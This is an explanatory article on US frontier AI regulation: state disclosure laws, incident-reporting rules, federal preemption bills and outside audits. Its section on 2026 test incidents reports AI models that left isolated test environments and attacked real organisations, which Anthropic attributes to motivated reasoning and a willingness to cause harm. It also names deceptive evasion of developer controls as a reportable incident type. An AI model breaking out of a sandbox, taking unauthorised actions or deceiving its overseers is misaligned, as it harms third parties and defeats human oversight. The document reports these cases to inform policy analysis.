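# "Common-sense" rules for frontier AI and the risks of regulatory capture and overreach

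## The dispute over rules for frontier AI

Frontier AI regulation consists of laws and proposed laws that place duties on companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of the duties under discussion look modest. They require developers to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, report serious incidents, let outsiders check their work and test models before release. Supporters call these measures common sense. Critics say they can shield large companies from competition, fall under the control of the firms they govern, or grow into broad government power over a technology. In the United States, the dispute involves Congress, the White House and a few state legislatures, above all California's.

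### Terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) narrowed the term to models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. It says "could" because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, and sometimes only after releasing it. Officials need something they can measure beforehand, so legislators use proxies. The usual one is the computing power used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps). *Frontier AI Regulation* mentioned 10²⁶ FLOP as a level that perhaps no model had reached by 2023. SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, added a cost threshold and covered only models costing over $100 million to train,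 according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. All such proxies can miss frontier models, since better data or a better algorithm can produce one with less computing power.

An incumbent is a company already established in a market. In frontier AI, the word usually refers to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Regulatory capture occurs when those being regulated, or another special interest, steer regulation away from the public interest and towards their own. Before the financial crisis, for example, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many shaky mortgage-backed securities received top grades (Lorica, 2026, *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*). Although these agencies were private firms, they did a regulator's job while working for the banks they judged.

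Overreach is the use of regulatory power beyond its stated purpose, its legal basis or what the risk justifies. For example, if Congress set up an office to test whether models can help build weapons, and the office held back a model because officials disliked its answers about an election, it would be using its power for another purpose. This would be overreach even if no company had corrupted the office, and the office could do the same to any developer.

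A captured agency regulates the firms that influence it too lightly or their rivals too heavily, while an overreaching agency may regulate any firm too heavily. The remedies also differ and can conflict. Keeping officials at a distance from industry guards against capture, but it also cuts them off from the people who understand the models. Narrow powers guard against overreach, but they may leave an agency unable to enforce its rules against a firm with good lawyers.

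### The case for rules

The basic argument for regulation is that the market gives developers too little reason to be careful. Part of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who neither built it nor bought it, which economists call an externality. For example, if a criminal used a model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital would pay for the damage while the developer kept its revenue from the model.

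Competition makes this worse. A company that holds a model back for three months of tests may lose customers to one that does not, so each company might prefer a world in which all of them test and still skip the tests when acting alone. On this view a rule does for the developers what they cannot do singly. Some of them say as much. According to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, leaders of frontier companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. (An incumbent hoping to slow its rivals would say the same thing, which is why critics give such statements little weight.)

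Frontier companies also know more about their models than customers and officials do. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, observes that these companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. Customers and officials see what the companies choose to show them. Even the companies don't know everything their models can do. Anderljung and colleagues point out that users keep finding new ways to draw abilities out of a model after its release, and that nobody can test for every task a general-purpose model might do.

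Mistakes are also hard to undo. Running a model costs far less than training one, so many more people can misuse a model than can build one. When Meta gave selected researchers access to its LLaMA model in 2023, users posted the trained parameters on public websites within a week, in violation of the terms of access. Anderljung and colleagues use cases like this to argue that rules have to apply before release, and perhaps during development, because a model can be leaked or stolen before it is sold.

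### Break-ins during tests

The dispute began to involve real incidents in the summer of 2026. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing records of its own cybersecurity tests. On July 30 it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. One model got into a production database, another published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems, and a third scanned roughly 9,000 targets, according to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach,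 2026).

In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it, and staff found it only while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of some 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else of similar severity. In all four cases, the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

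These cases fit the argument about outsiders well, since the affected organisations had no part in the tests. They fit the argument about knowledge even better, although Anthropic itself did not know of the January break-in for about seven months. A duty to report known incidents would therefore have produced no report, but a duty to look for incidents might have. The cases provide little evidence on competition, since nothing in the published accounts ties the misconfiguration to commercial hurry, and one company's disclosure prompted its rival's search.

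Critics of such rules can also cite the break-ins, which happened during safety testing with the models' usual cyber safeguards deliberately off. In Anthropic's four cases, an outside evaluation partner had built the test environments. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had its own incident when Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test for which the institute had given it access. A law that requires more outside testing creates more opportunities for such incidents unless it also requires secure test environments. Few people oppose that requirement. Lorica, who describes himself as cautious about new regulation, calls much of it basic hygiene.

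### The case against rules

Regulators make mistakes, and they have more chances to make them when a technology changes quickly. Lorica asks whether a proposed pause on "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that improves the process of building AI, would cover using a coding agent to tidy up a training pipeline. Without an enforceable definition, he is not sure what a ban would prohibit. Anderljung and colleagues, who favour regulation, warn of ossification, in which an early rule can fix current testing methods in law and developers keep following them after better ones exist.

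Lost innovation is harder to weigh because nobody can observe the products that companies never built. The losses may include safety work, since Anderljung and colleagues worry that heavy regulatory burdens would slow research on making AI reliable and so worsen the problem the rules address. In the American debate, critics more often object to fifty states writing separate laws. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, uses the experience of earlier digital technologies to argue that such a patchwork is costly, confusing and self-defeating. R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* adds that heavy regulation would let China take the lead.

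Entrenchment means that a rule strengthens the leading companies, which can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, and that startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Anderljung and colleagues concede that rules can have this effect and say that their designers should actively work against it.

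The last objection is that an official with the power to stop a dangerous model could use it to stop other models too. The R Street Institute makes this objection to a 291-page bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn. In its view, the bill also has free-speech and privacy problems and even raises the possibility of nationalising AI laboratories.

Both sides accept that companies know more about frontier AI than governments do, and much of the disagreement is over what follows from this. Supporters see it as the reason to regulate, while critics say it will lead regulators to make mistakes or rely on the industry for advice. Anderljung and colleagues themselves list regulators' limited expertise as a cause of capture. Ziosi describes the resulting problem as an evidence dilemma, in which acting early risks entrenching bad policy and waiting risks serious harm. Whether a given rule is worth having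 then depends on how much it requires, whom it applies to, and who enforces it.

### What "common sense" claims

People who call a policy "common sense" are claiming that it imposes little burden, has nearly universal support, and is obviously beneficial. They also imply that anyone who objects must have a hidden motive.

The California bills show how the label is used. Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, presented SB 1047 as a set of "clear, predictable, common-sense safety standards". When the bill reached the governor, Wiener claimed low cost, calling it "a light touch, commonsense measure" that wrote into law what the largest companies had already promised to do. In the same press release, his office claimed agreement by citing "overwhelming, bipartisan support" in polls, and obvious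 benefit by listing cyberattacks and chemical, nuclear and biological weapons among the dangers the bill would guard against. The bill's sponsors, among them the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, spoke of guardrails in similar terms.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, saying that it overreached and applied stringent standards to basic AI functions, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. A year later he signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53. The California Governor's Office praised its "commonsense guardrails" in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), and Wiener used the same phrase. Yet Wiener described SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law. The phrase fitted both bills, so it gave the governor no basis for choosing between them.

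Opponents of regulation also use the phrase "common sense". In July 2025, PBS reported, President Trump asked for "one common sense federal standard that supersedes all states". The R Street Institute also wants "common-sense policies", by which it means a light federal framework with no new rulemaking body. The phrase was thus used in Sacramento for a state law on frontier developers and in Washington for stopping states from passing such laws.

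Broad support for a rule also does little to settle whether it is reasonable. Meta called SB 53 a positive step, and the KQED headline *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* suggests one reason. Companies may support a rule because it is reasonable or because it requires nothing they object to, and their support alone doesn't show which.

### What the polls measure

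Americans favour regulating AI by margins seen on few other political questions. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes a 2025 Gallup survey in which 97% said that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, and 80% wanted the government to keep such rules even if AI then developed more slowly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in early 2026 that 65% thought the government had done too little. Nearly eight in ten voters told Fox News that federal action was extremely or very urgent. In an August Rutgers survey, 59% of respondents favoured strict regulation and 25% favoured minimal regulation to encourage innovation. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, as Bloomberg reported it in Claims Journal, 91% called guardrails important and 81% put safety ahead of innovation. In the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported in October,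 64% said that AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly.

A majority of likely voters supported federal oversight in all eight question wordings tested in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), with support ranging from 59% to 78%. Answers to a related question depended heavily on the alternative offered. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose to ban the data centre, but only 38% did when the alternative was one with mandatory safeguards.

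The polls are much less informative about which rules people want. Gallup asked only who should write them. 54% named the US government and 53% said companies should work out a shared set together, so some respondents chose both, though these are very different institutions. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% supported publishing safety-test results, 89% supported independent review before release, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky system. But 43% of the same sample thought the industry's own proposals mainly served the companies, while 9% thought they mainly protected the public. Asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56% said they did not know enough to answer.

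People also want things that may conflict. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% agreed that staying ahead of China is important, but the results do not show how they would rank that against safety.

Polls suggest most Americans would support requiring independent experts to test frontier models before release, but the effect of such a rule depends on its details. It would affect a handful of rich companies if the coverage threshold were high and the government paid the testers. The rule could keep a startup out of the market if the threshold were lower, developers had to pay and testers had no deadline. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, divides people who otherwise agree. CNBC reported that two rival political groups spent heavily against each other in the 2026 elections although both back some guardrails, and that their biggest differences concerned whether one federal standard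 should override state laws. Only 16% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents would bar states from regulating AI at all.

### From disclosure to approval

The measures under debate form a ladder. Each rung moves more of the decision out of the developer's hands.

| Measure | What the developer does | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publishes its safety plan and reports incidents | The developer |
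| Audit | Opens its models and procedures to an outside assessor | Usually the developer, with the assessor's findings in view |
| Pre-release approval | Submits the model and waits for clearance | A regulator or an authorised tester |

Disclosure gives officials little power to abuse, but it leaves the company to write its own plan. How well an audit works depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. Requiring approval can stop a bad model before it does damage, but it can also stop a good one. Anderljung and colleagues add a stricter option, which is to require a licence to develop a model at all. They reserve licensing of any kind for the highest-risk activities where other approaches look inadequate.

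The heads of three leading AI companies endorsed outside testing in the summer of 2026 but favored different institutions, Axios reports. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that can block releases from the day it starts work. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded body under federal oversight, starting with voluntary reviews that could later become mandatory. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposes a US-led international forum that certifies countries and companies.

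### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- 2023: Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, calls for a licensing regime. Anderljung and colleagues, whose co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, set out how licences might work.
- 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047 in February. The California Senate gives it final passage by 29 votes to 9 in August, and Newsom vetoes it in September. Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, again calls its safeguards common sense. Newsom commissions an expert report.
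- 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan in July. Newsom signs SB 53 on September 29, following the report's advice on transparency. In December Trump orders his staff to draft a federal framework that would preempt conflicting state laws, as National Governors Association's *In Summary* recounts.
- March 2026: The White House releases that framework on March 20, and Kraus (2026) notes early support from House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senator Ted Cruz.
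- Summer 2026: Washington twice steps in to restrict or delay access to new frontier models, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's. OpenAI and Anthropic disclose their break-ins. The House has a bill before it, the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, describes.
- September 2026: Senate negotiators draft a bill with a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models and preemption of state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. On September 29 Trump announces that industry leaders have instead agreed to voluntary measures, including third-party safety assessments.
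- October 2026: Senator Maria Cantwell's framework draws Londono's mixed review. Anthropic offers its own bill, which would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states with frontier AI laws: California, New York and Illinois.
- Early December 2026: Congress has still not passed a frontier AI statute, and the binding American rules written specifically for frontier models remain those of the states.

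## Laws that require disclosure and incident reports

The three state frontier AI laws let developers decide whether to release a model but require them to disclose information. California's SB 53 came first and took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which legislators later amended to bring it closer to California's law, and Illinois' SB 315 follow most of SB 53's structure.

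### What a developer must publish

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as any company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a large frontier developer as one whose revenue also exceeds a threshold. Only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework, which is their plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

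Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* lists the topics the framework must cover. The company must describe how it follows national and international standards, how it uses independent assessors, who inside the company is responsible, how it protects the parameters of unreleased models from theft, and how it would respond to an incident. It must review the framework every year.

The law doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or name a test that a model must pass, but it requires a company to follow whatever it has published, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. A company that promises to run a particular biology test before every release breaks the law if it skips the test, while a company that promises only "appropriate evaluations" could skip the same test and would probably still comply.

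The other document is a transparency report, due when the company releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an old one. Every frontier developer must disclose basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role third parties played, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. A startup that trained a frontier model on little revenue would therefore have to publish the model's intended uses, but not an assessment of whether it could help someone make a nerve agent.

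Goodwin, a law firm, adds that companies can put all this in the system card or model card, the technical document that leading developers already publish with a new model. Brookings likewise says that much of the law codifies what the major companies already claim to do.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The state laws define four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is unauthorised access to a model's parameters that leads to death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk. The third is a loss of control over a model, if it results in death or injury. The fourth is a model using deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

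Except in cases of deception, this definition covers an incident only after someone has been harmed. If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model's parameters, the developer would have no duty under this definition to tell the state until someone was harmed, even though a warning would be most useful on the day of the theft.

The break-ins of summer 2026, in which Claude models entered the systems of outside organisations, also fit SB 53's definition of an incident poorly. The published accounts mention no deaths or injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. They also describe attacks on outsiders, while the deception clause covers a model deceiving its developer. On a plain reading, SB 53's incident rule did not require Anthropic to disclose any of the four cases.

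Drafters in Congress seem to have noticed the problem. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that a June 2026 federal draft, the Great American AI Act, removed the requirement of actual harm, though it also left out deception. The July text of its successor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), restores deception and still requires no injury for theft of parameters or loss of control. It is arguable whether the break-ins would count even then. The bill's definitions do not explain "loss of control", and a model that attacks a real company because its operators told it the company was simulated is, in one sense, doing what they asked.

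### Deadlines, whistleblowers and penalties

In California, developers must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert law enforcement or a public safety agency within 24 hours. The office also takes reports from the public. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* and the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison show how the other two states' rules differ.

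| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
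| Notice of rights and anonymous channel for staff | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ownership filings with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yes |

A shorter deadline gets officials involved sooner, but the first report will contain less information. After 72 hours, a company may know that someone took its model's parameters but not who did it or how. For that reason, the FRONTIER Act, which also sets a 72-hour deadline, lets developers amend their reports.

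Whistleblower rules matter more here than they would under a law with inspectors, because the developer's own staff may be the only people who know that a report is false or missing. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who raise certain safety concerns, but only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Large developers must also tell these employees their rights and give them an anonymous way to report internally. A salesperson with the same concerns would have to rely on general employment law, as would most workers in New York.

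The fines are small for these companies. A $1 million penalty is 0.02% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $5 billion a year. The FRONTIER Act would treat each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation, so a report 30 days late could cost up to $30 million. The Great American AI Act had the same rule. The Future of Privacy Forum cautioned that the draft's penalties might be less stringent than those in the state laws, which have no clear daily cap and might allow several penalties for the same day.

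### What California left out

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone much further than SB 53. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) notes that SB 53 lacks the earlier bill's prohibitions on deployment, mandatory audits and dedicated regulatory board. SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely.

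The biggest change from SB 1047 to SB 53 is probably the removal of the ban on deployment, which some will see as a loss and others as an improvement. SB 1047 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the attorney general could have gone to court over a violation. SB 53 lets the developer release such a model if it has published a framework, followed it and described the risks honestly.

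Supporters call this approach light-touch. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank generally opposed to regulation, approves of SB 53 in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. It argues that disclosure leaves developers free to experiment and lets legislators base later rules on risks that have shown up in practice. It also likes that SB 53 refers to existing national and international standards instead of creating California ones. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* records that critics still called the requirements potentially burdensome, while Newsom offered the law as a blueprint for other states.

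He was less enthusiastic on another occasion. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes him as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough." (The group campaigns for stronger rules, so it had every reason to pick that line.)

### Disclosure as a source of evidence

The law is meant to address the evidence dilemma, in which acting early and waiting both carry risks. If legislators only wait, they may learn nothing, because the companies hold the information. The law requires the companies to disclose evidence that legislators can use to write later rules.

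*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, called the approach "trust but verify". The companies choose their own precautions, on the assumption that they understand the technology best, and the state checks what they say. In principle, an outside researcher can then compare two companies' frameworks and see that only one tests for a given danger. Incident reports can show that a kind of failure people thought was rare happens every month. A company that has told the public it runs a test should also find it harder to drop that test quietly when a rival's launch puts it under pressure.

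Stanford's analysis compares SB 53 with a set of principles for AI law, finds only partial or vague alignment, and concludes that the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions". That criticism seems right about the frameworks but too harsh about the transparency reports, in which large developers must publish the results of their risk assessments. A company that found its model could help build a weapon would have to publish that finding or mislead the public about it.

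These laws are weaker on verification than on disclosure. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Companies can also redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, though California makes them keep the redacted material for five years. The FRONTIER Act would make them send an unredacted copy to the Commerce Department, which would at least let one official compare the full text with the public version.

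### The first year in California

SB 53 has produced public documents but little public evidence about incidents so far. The Office of Emergency Services will not start releasing anonymised summaries of the reports it receives until 2027, according to the Reason Foundation. Until then, outsiders cannot tell how many reports companies have filed or whether officials have acted on them. The public knows about the most serious cases of 2026 mainly from the companies' own announcements, many of which were probably voluntary under SB 53's definition of an incident.

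The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), led by Scott Singer, is a guide to implementing SB 53. Singer and his co-writers think the law is a critical first step and that California's experience can inform federal policy. At the end of the law's first year, they still list many unsettled questions, including which companies it should cover, how detailed a framework has to be, and how officials should sort serious incident reports from trivial ones. They also say California must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and must strengthen the network of people able to evaluate models.

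Those are large gaps in a scheme meant to collect and check evidence. The criticism is more credible because the writers sympathise with the law. Two of them, Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, worked on the California report that proposed "trust but verify", and Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic.

The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, assessed the law favourably in October. It considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can, and it values the law for holding developers to their safety commitments. Think tanks like this rarely endorse new mandates on industry. But the institute's argument is mainly about what kind of rule suits a fast-changing technology, and it does not depend on anything companies have filed.

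Europe's experience suggests how a vague reporting duty can fail. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Institute for Law & AI says in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident of May 2026, named after a public library of software packages. Nor has the company said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal the following month. The institute thinks legal uncertainty about what the duty covers may partly explain this. OpenAI may have had other reasons, but when the definition is unclear, a company with good lawyers can usually find a respectable argument for not reporting. California's definition is clearer, but it excludes too much.

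It is therefore too early to say that disclosure has failed, but there is also little evidence yet that it works. Changing the definition to include thefts and break-ins that hurt nobody would add very little work for developers, who have to investigate such events anyway, and would probably produce more useful evidence than a longer framework.

### Fifty sets of rules

Critics of differing state laws fear that a developer might one day face fifty sets of definitions, deadlines and agencies. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act give this as a main reason for their bill, which would set uniform national standards.

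The patchwork of state laws on frontier models is small so far. Three states have such laws, which use nearly the same definitions and require the same main documents. A developer can write one framework, post it once and build its incident procedure around the 72-hour deadline, which also meets California's requirement. New York and Illinois add another agency to notify and an ownership filing. The Illinois audit is the only difference that adds much cost. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds signs of an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of it.

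More states could mean more divergence, since the next legislature doesn't have to copy California. But the objection is stronger against other AI laws, such as California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of their training data. *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) points out that AB 2013 has no size threshold, so it applies to startups and open-source developers as well as large companies. A two-person company has no compliance department to handle even a small extra duty in each state.

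### From a ten-year moratorium to a three-year one

Preemption is the usual answer to the patchwork of state laws, but Congress has had trouble agreeing on it. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the budget bill, then offered a five-year version as a compromise. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating preemption language again, according to Quinlan (2025) in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

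In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more modest proposal, the Great American AI Act, as a discussion draft. It would have barred states for three years from adopting or enforcing any law that specifically regulated the development of an AI model. States would have kept their general laws and their power over how companies offer and use AI products. In exchange, the bill would have written most of the state acts' disclosure duties into federal law.

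Development and use are hard to separate. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a chatbot law. A state could probably still regulate how a company offers a chatbot to the public, but if the same law forced the company to change how it trained or tested the underlying model, a court might decide that the state was regulating development.

Few groups supported the draft without reservations. A safety group said the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* described opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it as written. The institute wanted the draft to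 displace fewer state laws and give federal agencies somewhat stronger powers.

### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Its preemption clause, section 9, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. States could still regulate the use of AI, protect minors, set terms for their own purchases, and enforce laws that don't target AI developers. In reactions that Capitol Releases collected, Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, welcomed the narrower preemption and the bill's auditing provisions.

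Section 9 does cover narrower subjects than the June draft, but it has no expiry date, whereas the June draft's preemption would have ended after three years. The word "new" could also be disputed in court. It could mean that section 9 leaves in place the duties SB 53 already imposes, or that it preempts any state duty beyond the federal ones. The sponsors want a uniform national standard, which suggests the second reading.

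AB 2013 would probably fall outside the bill's list of subjects, because its data summaries have little to do with catastrophic risk. Oddly, the bill would then override the state laws that burden a few rich companies but leave in place one that burdens startups. The list also omits a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, the part of SB 1047 that the industry most disliked, so a state could at least argue that it was free to pass one.

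The FRONTIER Act also leaves a gap for smaller models. Its federal duties begin at 10²⁶ operations, but Section 9's protection from state law covers anyone who builds or owns an AI model. If a small company had a specialised model that was very good at designing viruses, the Act would not require it to publish its safety tests, and a state could not pass a law aimed at AI developers that did.

A state attorney general who opted in would receive the federal incident reports and could sue for penalties. The US attorney general could intervene, however, and a federal case over the same violations would block or pause the state's case. This would protect companies from paying twice, but a state could not pursue its own case even if it thought the federal one was too lenient.

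Safety groups worry most about a weak federal rule that also bars states from setting stricter ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation made this argument before either bill existed, saying that SB 53 was acceptable as a state law but unfit to be the national standard. The reasons for requiring disclosure support both federal and state rules. A single federal office would collect every incident report, making patterns easier to spot than if three state agencies kept separate files. But if nobody yet knows how to write a good reporting rule, it helps to have Illinois try an audit and New York a shorter deadline while California tries neither. A federal minimum that let states go further would keep most of both benefits, but developers wouldn't get the uniform rules they want.

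### Congress in December 2026

On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of a SAFE AI Act that would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers. In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. The sponsors were still asking for advice on the legislative text.

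None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, including the FRONTIER Act, will have to be reintroduced.

The next Congress looks more eager to regulate. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) notes that new legislation will still have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation, and hopes that this will push both sides towards modest rules. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterm elections, though she thinks the elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

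## Outside auditors and industry-run regulators

Under the disclosure laws, the public mostly has to take a developer's word for what it did. An outside assessment lets someone else examine the evidence, but its value depends on how it is set up. Suppose a developer picks and pays its own assessor, hands over a set of slides and asks whether it has followed its own safety framework. The public would learn very little from a clean report. It would learn much more if a government office had picked the assessor, the assessor had spent a month working with the model itself, and the question was whether the model was safe enough to release. Laws also differ in what follows a bad finding, which may be a paragraph on the company's website or an order to stop.

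### Checking a company against its own plan

Illinois is the only state that requires an outside audit of frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act would create a national audit requirement and might override the Illinois one, depending on how courts read the bill's preemption clause.

Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the national audit would cover any frontier developer that, over the previous three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Each year the company would hire an auditor. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the company could not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor would get access to staff, systems and unredacted records, although the company could restrict note-taking and copying and make the auditor work on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would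 have to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The auditor checks only whether the company has substantially complied with its own framework, so a company that promised little could pass easily, as under SB 53. But this bill lets the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks. It also makes following the framework a legal duty, so an auditor who found a serious lapse would give the Attorney General evidence for a fine.

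The ban on tying auditors' fees to their findings probably matters less than it seems to, because auditors still want next year's contract and the company decides who gets it.

### Licensed verification organisations

A more ambitious kind of assessor judges whether the company's plan is good enough. The idea draws heavily on "regulatory markets", a proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In such a market, the government sets the standards and licenses private bodies to check that companies meet them. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* describes a 2024 workshop where 33 experts examined the proposal.

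California's SB 813, a bill pending in April 2026, would create a voluntary system of outside review. A state commission would set standards and license independent verification organisations, and a company that passed a review by one of them would get some protection from lawsuits (Thomas 2026). In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Mark Thomas, then a law student at Harvard, objects that companies would have no direct role in writing the standards, so the commission would lack their knowledge. He adds that a voluntary scheme cannot stop companies from cutting corners to keep up with rivals, because the worst offender can stay out.

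The FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to retain a licensed organisation to assess its risk controls continuously, including for models it uses only internally. At least every six months, the organisation would send its findings to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time. The company could not negotiate over a finished report before officials saw it, but could still argue with the assessor while the work was under way.

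To get a licence, an applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. The bill leaves the detailed rules on conflicts of interest and funding to the Commerce Department. It explicitly bans financial interests and results-based fees only in the section on yearly compliance audits, so the licensed assessors, who have the harder job, would depend on rules the department has not yet written.

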